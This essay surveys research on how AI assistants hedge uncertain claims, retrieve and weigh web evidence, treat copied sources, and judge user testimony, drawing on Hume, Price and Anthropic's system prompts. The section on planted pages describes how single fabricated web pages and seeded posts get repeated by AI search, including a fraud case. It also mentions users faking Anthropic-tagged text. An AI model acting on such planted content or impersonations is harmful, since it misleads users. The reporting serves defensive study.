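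The document also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Giving no answer ranks above giving a hedged wrong one, so a hedge reduces the harm of an error but doesn't remove it. The formula for a confidence threshold, *t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*), therefore still applies, with smaller values of *H* and *B*. Suppose that a right date stated as fact earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, which gives a threshold of 75%. If a hedge cuts the gain from a right date to 0.8, because the user may have to check it, and the loss from a wrong one to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 38%. The 1961 answer, at 40%, is just above this threshold, so it is worth giving with a hedge but not as fact.

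OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the document. The first, on 18 December 2025, was mainly about teenage users. The second, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes mention no change to the ranking or the recommended phrases, though both updates also included small edits. In the October version, OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully follow the document.

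### Whether models use hedging words consistently

A model that uses "perhaps" in an unusual way could still be useful if it always used the word the same way, since users could learn how much confidence it indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions for this kind of consistency. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by questioning it repeatedly, then averaged the estimates over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase. If its sentences with "I think" averaged 70%, they took "I think" to mean 70% confidence for that model on that set of questions.

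These meanings stayed fairly consistent on new questions of the same kind. GPT-5's confidence in a sentence differed from the average for the phrase it used by 0.11. When the average came from a different task, the difference grew to 0.26. So a user who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one task could badly misjudge it on another.

The phrases also had similar meanings. Confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, but the averages for different phrases were close together. Gemini-3.1-Pro seems more stable than GPT-5, with differences of 0.08 within a task and 0.12 between tasks, but its phrases were also among the hardest to tell apart, which limits how far their meanings can shift.

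Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order of confidence from task to task. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orderings was 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match), but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. For Gemini-2.5-Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was an exception and stayed at about 0.78.

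On this evidence, readers should notice whether a model hedges but shouldn't read much into the difference between "probably" and "possibly". OpenAI's scheme has three levels (a plain statement, "I think" and "I don't know"), which is about as many as the tested models could distinguish. The study did not include the newest models, which may do better.

A model could also hedge consistently for the wrong reason. Yona and colleagues warn that training might teach it a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name looks rare. The model would then hedge even on obscure facts that it has firmly stored.

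### Whether hedges help readers

Much of the research on how readers interpret hedging words, including the faithfulness scores above, uses language models as the readers. People may interpret these words differently from the models and from one another. The same word can also suggest different odds in different settings, such as when "probably fine" describes a day-old sandwich or a lift cable.

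Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether hedges help readers spot wrong answers. They ranked a model's responses by its confidence and reworded the least confident ones to sound unsure, without changing their content, varying the share they reworded from none to all. If targeted hedging worked, readers should have judged the answers most accurately when the researchers reworded only some of them.

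In most settings, the best result came from hedging either every response or none. Hedging every response thus helped at least as much as hedging selectively, but the gains were typically below 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This is discouraging for faithful uncertainty, but it doesn't test it directly. The readers were three AI models. Their judgments agreed moderately well with those of 19 students in a separate check on answers to 40 maths problems, but that check did not test hedges. Zhu and colleagues also measured confidence using the probabilities of the model's words, its own stated score, and its estimate of whether its answer was true, rather than by asking repeatedly. Their readers had to call each answer right or wrong, whereas a person who sees "I think it was 1961" can look the date up before relying on it.

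Adding information helped more than changing the tone. Readers' scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked the individual claims in a response to a factual question and the researchers marked the doubtful ones. Readers can learn which claim to doubt from a note that a particular date failed a check, but not from a general "I'm not certain."

People may dislike even a useful hedge. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that people prefer decisive answers, and reply that a model can express doubt about one date or one line of code without hedging the rest of its answer. That would reduce clutter, but people would still find an assistant that sounds certain appealing.

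### Hedging about a private fact

The model's guesses for the school's opening year clustered around 1961 because the year had left some trace in its training data. A model has no such trace of the day a particular landlord repainted a stairwell. If its guesses for that day scatter across the calendar, its confidence in any one date is close to zero, and "possibly 3 May" would be misleading because the model has no more reason to name 3 May than 4 May.

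Making the guess less specific doesn't make it useful. If all 365 dates are equally likely, a claim needs to cover 274 of them to have a 75% chance of being right. "On or before 1 October" covers that many, but the tenant would learn nothing about the stairwell from it.

A model's guesses about a private fact can agree with each other. If a user asks what colour their landlord painted the stairwell, the model might answer "white" nine times out of ten because white is a common colour for stairwells. Repeating the question would then suggest 90% confidence, though the model has no record of that stairwell. "Probably white" may be a good guess, but the user could easily take it as information about their own building.

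The wording therefore has to give the reason for the doubt as well as its degree. Yona and colleagues make the related argument that a single confidence score is not enough, since a model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't recall the answer. When asked about the stairwell, an assistant could write "landlords often choose white, but I have no information about yours". The tenant can then use the general fact without mistaking it for a report about their own stairwell.

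Guesses about people need more caution. If a user asks what a colleague said about them at a private meeting, the answer "she may have criticised your work" is hedged and could be true of almost any meeting. But it suggests a specific accusation against the colleague without evidence, and the user may remember the accusation after forgetting that it was a guess.

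## The case for looking it up, and where retrieval fails

The strongest argument for retrieval is that a record can supply the missing fact, while a hedge can only tell the user how little the assistant knows. If someone asks when a village school opened, the assistant should find the year in a record, such as the school's log book, rather than infer it, and should show the user where to check.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tested an extreme version of this idea. They trained small models on text in which software had replaced most names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184. These models learned grammar and some reasoning but hardly any facts about named things. For each one, a matching model was trained on the original text. Given Wikipedia passages to read, one placeholder-trained model answered 44.9%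 of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for its match. The placeholder-trained model also declined to answer more often, on 19% of questions compared with 11%.

Both models depended heavily on the search. The one trained without names scored 89.4 out of 100 when the results included the right passage and 62.7 when they didn't. Its counterpart's score fell from 86.1 to 54.3. If a page is wrong, a model with few stored facts also has little to check it against, so memory remains useful even to an assistant that looks everything up.

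Retrieval usually works. ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) mentions an analysis, reported by The New York Times, in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were accurate about nine times in ten. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". To look something up, an assistant has to decide to search, find a page, judge its source, reconcile the page with its memory and word the answer. It can make mistakes at every step when the fact is an obscure one about a single person or place.

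### Deciding whether to search

Searching for everything wastes time and money, and it can give irrelevant text to a model that already had the right answer. But a model that searches too rarely is left with old information, which is a particular risk when the question is about recent events. Some chatbots, for example, denied that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had been captured.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should search. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had models judge scientific claims and state their confidence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 23.5 percentage points. Combining two other signals reduced the gap to 12.9 points.

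One signal is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false". The other comes from prompting the model to explain the claim twice, first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned that the capital is Canberra mentions Canberra both times, so its explanations agree. The explanations are more likely to contradict each other if the model hasn't learned this.

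Wang and colleagues' system answers from memory only when its verdict is firm and its explanations agree. If the verdict is firm but the explanations conflict, it searches for the disputed point. If the explanations agree but the verdict is weak, it first works out what information it lacks and then searches for that. If the verdict is weak and the explanations conflict, it searches repeatedly. On claims that require combining several facts, the system scored 0.76 out of 1 at identifying false ones with GPT-4o, while the most comparable earlier system scored 0.66.

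Neither signal would help a model that had learned the misprinted opening year for the school, since it might give 1951 with complete confidence every time and never search. For specific facts, the type of question may be a better guide to when to search than the model's confidence. An assistant should look up a shop's opening hours or last week's council vote however confident it is, because such facts change or are too recent to be in its training data.

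### Finding a page about the right thing

A failed search can be evidence against a claim if a true claim would probably have left a public record. American football teams publish their rosters, so if a man says he plays in the National Football League (NFL) and no roster lists him, he is almost certainly lying. But nobody publishes lists of repainted stairwells, so a search would find nothing whether or not the landlord had done the work. That result should not make the assistant more doubtful of the tenant's claim about the stairwell.

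However, search engines usually return the closest match, which may be about someone else with the same name. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of Maria Lopez, who runs a local bakery, and the top result gives 14 June for a Maria Lopez. If the page doesn't mention a bakery and is equally likely to be about any of five women with that name, there is about a 1 in 5 chance that the date is for the right woman. Asking the model again won't expose the problem, because it will read the same page and give the same date. The model needs to check that a second detail matches, such as the town or the bakery.

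Businesses can also share names with other businesses, sometimes because one is deliberately copying the other. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands and what the brands' regional websites were. Some answers included sites that impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned against it. The problem was worst for smaller brands, probably because they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

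### Planted pages

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It took him about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. The page was fiction and named Germain as the best, but ChatGPT and Google's AI soon repeated its claims. Gizmodo points out that hardly anyone searches for this topic, which made it easy to dominate. The same is true of most specific claims. Unlike a false page about Einstein's birthday, which has to compete with countless correct ones, a false page about a private person may be the only page about them.

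Other planted pages have done harm. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, a man in Oregon used AI Overviews poisoned by such pages to pass himself off as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how easily planted pages get into AI search answers. They invented a concept that no web page mentioned and posted articles about it on sites that are open to user posts and often cited by AI search services. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. Within seven days, eight of the ten services they tested had cited the articles. From a service's first citation onwards, 63% of answers cited one of the planted pages and 32% repeated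 a distinctive detail.

They also posted articles on a question of opinion that people had already discussed widely. Only three services cited these articles. After the first citation, 19% of answers cited them and 3.5% repeated a planted detail. Existing pages on a topic thus seem to offer some protection, which obscure facts lack. Where the articles are posted also matters. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog attracted no citations within a week, whereas Germain's personal site worked at once. Germain is a BBC reporter, so his site probably ranks higher than a new blog, and he also had less competition.

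In 2026, ProPublica's reporters were investigating a Texas businessman when they came across a website for one of his companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil. The company legally exists, but almost everything on the site appears to be invented, and the businessman's lawyer denied any connection with it. Google's AI Overview nevertheless described the company as genuine and listed it among the winners of an industry award.

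The reporters found the problem by checking details against other records. They found no trace of the executives online, and the phone numbers were dead and appeared in listings for a baklava caterer and a taxi service. The web address dated from that year and led to a company that sells an AI website builder, and the site's code still contained a message from such a tool. An assistant could do several of these checks, but they take far longer than summarising the page. Google told ProPublica that for uncommon search terms "there might not be high quality information published that matches the query". If so, the summary should have included a warning that it relied on the company's own website.

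### When several pages repeat one source

A second page seems to confirm the first, but only if its author got the information separately. Suppose an assistant is checking whether a village shop closed last week. Before searching, it puts the odds at 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. A page reporting the closure is four times likelier to appear if the shop really closed than if it didn't. For each new page, the assistant multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence that the page adds:

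one page: 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50%

two independent pages: 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 80%

two copies of one source: 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1, or 50%.

The copy doesn't change the odds, because an editor would reprint the story whether or not it was true. An assistant that mistook the copy for separate reporting would be 80% confident when it should be at 50%. With three copies it would reach 94%, and the right figure would still be 50%. A page planted by someone who would have published it whether or not it was true also leaves the odds unchanged, so a dozen such pages should leave the probability at 20%.

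Many reports are only partly independent. Two reporters might phone the same shopkeeper and each mishear something different. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports such reports are worth, using a simple model where each one has a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

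Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 by the five-word sequences they shared. They found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles, and the true share is probably higher because their sample left out most of the collection. Of 150 pairs they examined, 52 carried the same news-agency story and 40 came from papers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

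They then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. Four models read claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets, and answered true or false. Eighty of the claims were false in the researchers' made-up world. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of these false claims.

| Share of lies accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
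|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models had no way to spot the lies, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Llama 3.2 and phi4 therefore went wrong by becoming much more confident after reading two reprints of a report, not by accepting the report in the first place. Forcing a choice between true and false doesn't explain the result, because even when phi4 could also answer "unsure", it accepted 33% of the lies after one report and 96% after three copies.

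Llama 3.2 seemed to react to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to differences in wording, which are easy to fake because anyone can have a language model rewrite a story three ways. It also overreacted to the note. If it had counted the three copies as one source, it should have accepted about 64% of the lies, as it did after one report. It accepted none, and with three copies it called 90% of them false, even though one news story is still some reason to believe a claim.

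### When a page contradicts the model's memory

Whether an assistant should believe a page or its own memory depends on how strong each is. Suppose a model is 40% confident (odds of 2 to 3) that a school opened in 1961, and then finds a page that gives 1958. If such a page is four times as likely to appear when 1961 is wrong as when it is right, the model's odds should fall to 2 to 12, and its confidence to 14%. A model that began at 95% (19 to 1) should still be 83% confident after reading the same page. So a decent page should usually override a vague memory of an obscure fact, but not a firm memory of a famous one.

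Models don't follow this pattern reliably. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models several times, without evidence, whether each claim in a set was true. They called a model confident about a claim if its verdict never changed. They then showed the model genuine evidence if its verdict was wrong, or evidence that GPT-4o had falsified, for instance by swapping a name, if its verdict was right.

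A separate test used true claims about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. It included only claims the models had got wrong from memory, and again supplied genuine evidence. The results for four of the models were as follows.

| Model | Kept a confident right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a confident wrong verdict | Corrected an unsure wrong verdict | Accepted a new event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
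| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 60% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 47% | 89% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 30% | 31% | 40% | 97% |

All four models corrected their errors more often when they had been unsure than when they had been confident, as they should if confidence reflects the strength of a memory. But false evidence also overturned between 28% and 70% of the correct verdicts they had been confident about. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly from memory, the best result of the seven models, but only 45% after reading the false evidence.

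The figures for new events are harder to interpret. Because all those claims were true, a model that agreed with anything it had evidence for would score 100%, so Llama 3's 97% may be weak evidence of good judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, rejected about three-quarters of the events despite having accurate evidence about them. An assistant that behaved like this could search, find the right page and still deny that the event had happened.

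These models are older or fairly small, and size seems to help. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version balanced memory and evidence much better than the smaller ones. The test also required models to answer true or false, whereas some fact-checking tests allow "insufficient evidence".

False text can also make a model confidently wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested three open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters on 3,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with an accurate passage and 15 times with a passage that another model had rewritten to be plausible but false. The researchers picked out the questions that a model mostly got right from memory and mostly got wrong after reading the false passage. The uncertainty in the models' word choices stayed low,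 and for these questions it clustered even more tightly at the low end, even though a passage that contradicts a model's remembered answer should make it less certain.

Asking a model the same question several times is a less reliable way to estimate its doubt when it has the same false passage in front of it each time, because the passage may make its answers agree. An assistant that asked itself ten times when a school opened, with a page open that misprints the year as 1951, could get 1951 every time and write it without a hedge. To find out whether its memory disagrees, it would also have to answer without the page and compare the results.

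*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models most readily adopt errors that match their own guesses. A model that vaguely favours 1961 is more likely to accept a page that wrongly gives 1961 than one that wrongly gives 1874. Tests that insert arbitrary wrong values can therefore make models look safer than they are. This is a serious weakness for specific claims, because a small slip in a date or a confusion between two neighbouring villages produces a plausible error.

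### Source labels, source counts and attributed answers

Developers can reduce some of these failures by labelling each page with its publisher and origin. Metales and colleagues gave the models a table showing that all three copies came from the same news-agency story, without telling them how to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted 1% of the lies and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49%, but phi4 still accepted 88%. A label also has to be true to be useful. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a statement even when nothing in the conversation confirms that the source is genuine. In the copying experiment, however, attributing the copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets did not raise acceptance in any of the four models.

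A developer can also tell the model to count each source once, but Shao and colleagues found that this can backfire. They gave models six reports from two sources, with enough information to calculate the exact probability of a claim. When errors in reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost perfect answers without the instruction. With it, they used only one report from each source, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the errors were independent, but it did better when they were strongly correlated, as they are in copies. GPT-6 Luna gained slightly from the instruction even when the errors were independent. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on both the model and how strongly the errors are correlated, and a developer can test it by comparing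 the model's answers with and without it.

Software can look for the copies instead. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of about 15,000 real articles and showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Comparing the wording catches 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of those rewritten by a language model. To catch those, the researchers checked whether a later report mentioned any new people, places or organisations. This worked well on the machine rewrites but identified only 17% of real articles that journalists had derived from a shared source. The check also can't detect when people agree on a lie and write it up separately.

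The simplest remedy is to attribute the claim in the answer. "Thomas Germain is the best hot-dog eater among tech journalists" is false, but "a page on Thomas Germain's own website ranks him first" is true, and it gives the reader a reason to doubt the ranking. An assistant could write that the only page it found about Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals was the company's own. For the village school, it could write "the local history society's page gives 1961, and I found no other source", though a reader in a hurry may still remember only the year. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether a page is right to attribute a claim to it, but it does have to notice who published the page and whether the other results are copies.

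None of these remedies helps with a private fact such as the date the stairwell was repainted, because there is no page to label, count or attribute. An assistant that searches anyway might present general advice about how often landlords repaint as information about this building. It can instead ask the tenant for the invoice or the landlord's email or, with permission, search the tenant's messages. If the landlord never wrote anything down, the only evidence is what the tenant and the neighbours remember.

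## Believing, doubting or suspending judgement on what users report

A tenant tells an assistant that the landlord repainted the stairwell on 3 May, and the assistant has no invoice, web page or second witness to check this against. It can believe the tenant unless it has a reason to doubt the report. It can withhold belief until it has independent reason to trust the tenant. Or it can work out what would follow if the date were right, without judging whether it is.

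Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when to believe a witness and when to suspend judgement, mostly in debates about miracles. Their arguments also apply to users' everyday reports, because they concern what a hearer should do when the only evidence is a witness's word.

### Trusting by default or for a reason

David Hume argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that we believe witnesses because we have found that the facts usually match their reports. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary evidence. Hume wanted hearers to weigh the number of witnesses, their character, their manner of speaking, whether they contradict each other and how unusual the reported event is (Millican, 2025, *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*).

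Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are born with a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, small children would trust least, but they trust most. The modern philosopher Tyler Burge defends a similar default, that a hearer may accept what someone says unless there is a stronger reason not to. Elizabeth Fricker objects that this permits gullibility, and says hearers should watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or lacks the relevant knowledge.

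C. A. J. Coady challenged Hume's side by pointing out that hardly anyone has personally checked enough reports to know how reliable people are, so most of what we believe about their reliability also came from other people. Language models are an extreme case, since they have learned nearly everything from text that people wrote. They can check whether reports agree with each other, but they have never observed for themselves the things that people report.

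The two views often give the same result. Hume asked only for a reason to trust this sort of witness on this sort of matter, not for a second source for every claim. Tenants are usually right about whether somebody has painted their stairs, so a follower of Hume can believe this tenant. The views differ more when a hearer has no track record to go on, as with an anonymous post about an unfamiliar town. A follower of Reid would start by believing the post, while a follower of Hume would wait for a reason to trust it.

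An assistant that required separate proof of every claim would be stricter than Hume and nearly useless. For example, it would have to ask a user for the painter's invoice before helping them write a letter to the landlord.

### The newspaper and the man with the ticket

The tenant's claim gives an exact date, and any particular date was unlikely before the tenant spoke. A dispute between Hume and Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, centred on whether this kind of improbability is a reason for doubt. Hume held that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous. If we applied this maxim to events that are merely unlikely, we would reject any report that is more likely to be false than the event was to happen.

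Price replied in *Four Dissertations* (1767). *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes the fourth dissertation as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume. Price's best example was a lottery, which is easiest to follow with modern numbers.

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, and a newspaper that prints the right number 99% of the time reports that ticket 412,557 has won. By Hume's maxim, a reader should not believe the report, because the paper makes a mistake once in a hundred times and the ticket had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. But to print 412,557 wrongly, the paper has to make a mistake and also print this particular number out of the 999,999 wrong ones.

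Chance that the ticket won and the paper says so: 1/1,000,000 × 0.99

Chance that it lost and the paper says it won: 999,999/1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/999,999 = 1/1,000,000 × 0.01

The true report is 99 times as likely as the false one, so the reader should be 99% confident. The size of the lottery cancels out because adding tickets makes any given number less likely both to win and to be reported by mistake.

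Suppose a man with one ticket says he has won. He would certainly say so if he had won, and there is a 1% chance he would say so if he hadn't.

Chance that he won and says so: 1/1,000,000 × 1

Chance that he lost and says he won: 999,999/1,000,000 × 0.01, or about 1/100

The false report is now about 10,000 times as likely as the true one, because among a million such ticket holders, one has won and about 10,000 others say they have. The man and the newspaper are each wrong 1% of the time, but the newspaper's errors are spread over 999,999 numbers, while the man's false claim is always that he won.

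Price imagined a newspaper much less reliable than the modern one, right only two times in three, in a passage that Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*. He thought that even this paper should persuade its readers of unusual stories, such as the birth of triplets, despite odds of thousands to one against them. He called testimony "no more than SENSE at second-hand", and a person can read an unlikely number as easily as a likely one.

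Price also explained when a specific report should make us suspicious. If somebody says that ticket 1500 was drawn first, we believe it, but we hesitate if they say it was ticket 1. The two are equally likely to be drawn, but ticket 1 makes a better story, so people have more reason to invent it. In another of his cases, a group has bet on a number, and someone who knows about the bet reports that that number was drawn. The group would hardly believe him, though they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

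The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later quantified this in a chapter that Earman also reprints. A witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn holding a thousand numbers. If his false reports are equally likely to name any undrawn number, the chance that 79 was drawn is 90%. If he has bet on 79 and would name it in one false report out of nine, the chance falls to 7.5%.

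An exact date is not on its own a reason to doubt the tenant, because a tenant who misremembers could say 2 May or 10 May as easily as 3 May. But a motive for saying 3 May would be a reason for doubt. For example, if the lease gave the landlord until 30 April and promised a rent reduction for lateness, the tenant would gain money by giving any date in May.

As Price's stranger suggests, an assistant can consider how a user makes a claim. A tenant who mentions the date in passing and attaches the lease, without seeming to know about the deadline, gives stronger evidence than one who opens by demanding a reduction.

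### When an unlikely claim deserves doubt

The improbability of an event can weaken a report of it even when nobody means to deceive. Price denied this, and Earman shows that he was right about the lottery but wrong about questions with only two answers. In Laplace's example, an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten says that the white ball was drawn. The chance that he is right is 9 in 1,008, or just under 1%. This is so even if he is honest but misjudges colours, because whenever he mistakes the colour of a black ball, he reports a white one.

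Millican revises Hume's maxim to cover both kinds of case. On his version, a hearer should believe a report of an unlikely event only if a false report of that same event would be even less likely. The newspaper's report meets this condition because, if ticket 412,557 lost, the chance that the paper would name it is about 1 in 100 million, far below the 1 in a million chance that the ticket won. The ticket holder's claim fails it, because the chance that he would make a false claim is 1 in 100.

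Most of the events people report to an assistant are far more common than lottery wins. Suppose that landlords finish work on their rentals late 30% of the time, and that tenants who stand to gain from reporting lateness always do so when the work is late and 10% of the time when it isn't (these figures are invented). Before the tenant says anything, the odds that the work was late are 3 to 7. The tenant's report is ten times as likely if the work was late, so the odds become 30 to 7, or a probability of about 81%. The tenant is probably telling the truth despite having a motive to make the claim, because late work is common. A motive casts far more doubt on a claim that was very unlikely to begin with.

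People who want advice also have little reason to lie to an assistant about their own circumstances. Someone who invents a lottery win and asks how to invest the money gets advice they can't use.

Several witnesses can establish even a very unlikely event. Earman shows that they don't have to be right more often than wrong, so long as they are independent and each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. But if the tenant writes that two neighbours also remember 3 May, the assistant still has only one witness, because it has heard from the neighbours only through the tenant.

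### Reasoning from a report without endorsing it

An assistant often doesn't need to decide whether a report is true. If a user says that a tenant finished painting on 3 May, the assistant can write, "If he finished on 3 May and the lease gave him until 30 April, he was three days late." The tenant knows when he finished, but the assistant can't check that date. It can assert the whole sentence because it can check the lease and count the days.

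In an ordinary conversation, the assistant can take the tenant's date as given, as a solicitor works from a client's account. Attaching an "if" to everything the tenant says would be tiresome, so the assistant can state the condition once, where the outcome depends on it. It should be more careful with text that other people will rely on. A letter that the tenant signs can state the date as fact, because the tenant is the witness, but a summary that the assistant sends to a letting agent should attribute the date to the tenant.

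A conditional answer avoids the question if the tenant asks whether the landlord really finished on 3 May, perhaps because a neighbour remembers April. It also doesn't restrict who gets the information, since an assistant that writes "if you are a pharmacist, the lethal dose is..." has told every reader the dose.

Some beliefs also grow stronger when someone else reasons from them. If a user who shows signs of psychosis writes that the neighbours are pumping gas through the wall, an assistant that works out which pipes they would need adds to the story, even if it presents its reasoning as hypothetical. In the September 2026 system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude not to reinforce such beliefs. Claude can accept that the user is frightened without accepting that the neighbours are pumping gas.

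### Anthropic's rules on events after the cutoff

The same choice arises when users report news from after a model's knowledge cutoff, and Anthropic's published instructions show how one developer has handled it. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page contains the early instructions for its chat apps, and a later version, *System Prompts* (2026), adds those for the models of early 2026.

| Model | What Claude should do about claimed events after its cutoff |
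|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Never call them unverified, rumours or inaccurate; discuss them without confirming or denying them |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Tell the user that it can't know either way |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Neither agree with nor deny them |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (February and April 2026) | Avoid agreeing or denying, because it can't verify them with search turned off |
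| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Neither confirm nor deny those it can't verify without search |

Neutrality was therefore already the rule in 2024, alongside the ban on words like "rumours". The main change by 2026 was that Anthropic made neutrality depend on whether Claude has a search tool. If it does, it has a way to check the claim and no longer needs to stay neutral.

The 2024 ban usefully distinguishes between calling an event "unverified" and saying that the assistant can't know whether it happened. Calling the event "unverified" suggests that it is doubtful, when thousands of reporters may have verified it, whereas saying "I can't know" describes only the limits of the assistant's own knowledge.

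The ban on denial also makes sense because a model has no memory of an event after its cutoff, whether or not the event happened. The chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro treated a gap in their training data as evidence that it hadn't happened.

The case against confirming a user's report is that the user may mistake the assistant's answer for a second source. A report usually does make an event more likely, so if someone writes that their town's mayor resigned yesterday, the mayor probably did. But an assistant that replies "yes, the mayor resigned" is only repeating what the user told it. It can avoid misleading the user and still help by saying, "I have no information about that, but if the mayor has resigned, the deputy may take over for now." The 2024 prompt similarly allowed Claude to discuss an event and its implications as the user presented them.

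Anthropic made an exception for news about itself. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt about events after the model's cutoff. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The notice was Claude's only source for these events, and Anthropic told Claude to confirm them if anyone asked.

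Claude thus had to confirm the suspension when Anthropic reported it, though it would neither confirm nor deny the same claim from a user. The difference is reasonable, since Anthropic was in the best position to know whether it had suspended its own product, but it gives users a reason to impersonate Anthropic. In the September 2026 prompt, Anthropic warns Claude that users can add text to their own messages inside tags that appear to come from the company, and asks it to treat such text with caution.

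### What users say about their own lives

Claude can search for news about a mayor but not for what happened in a user's kitchen. The September prompt therefore includes a general statement that Claude's understanding of a situation depends on the user's account, "which Claude is not able to verify". The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 had no such statement.

Anthropic doesn't conclude from this that Claude should doubt users. The sentence comes from a passage about not making claims about anyone's mental state or motives, including those of people who aren't present. If a user writes that a colleague left them off an invitation, Claude can accept this, since the user saw the invitation list, and help with a reply. Unless the user has asked for that sort of speculation, Claude shouldn't add that the colleague feels threatened by them, because neither Claude nor the user can observe the colleague's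 reasons.

Under a similar instruction, when someone describes a bad experience with a crisis service, Claude should treat the experience as real. But it should not agree that all future help will go the same way, because that is a prediction and the user has witnessed only that one phone call.

Anthropic tells Claude not to take the user's word in some cases. Claude may reproduce song lyrics first published before 1929, but it has to rely on what it knows of a song's date, whatever the user says. It also has to refuse when someone pastes in lines one at a time and describes them as their own song. In these cases the claim would get users something Claude otherwise refuses, so they have a motive to make it.

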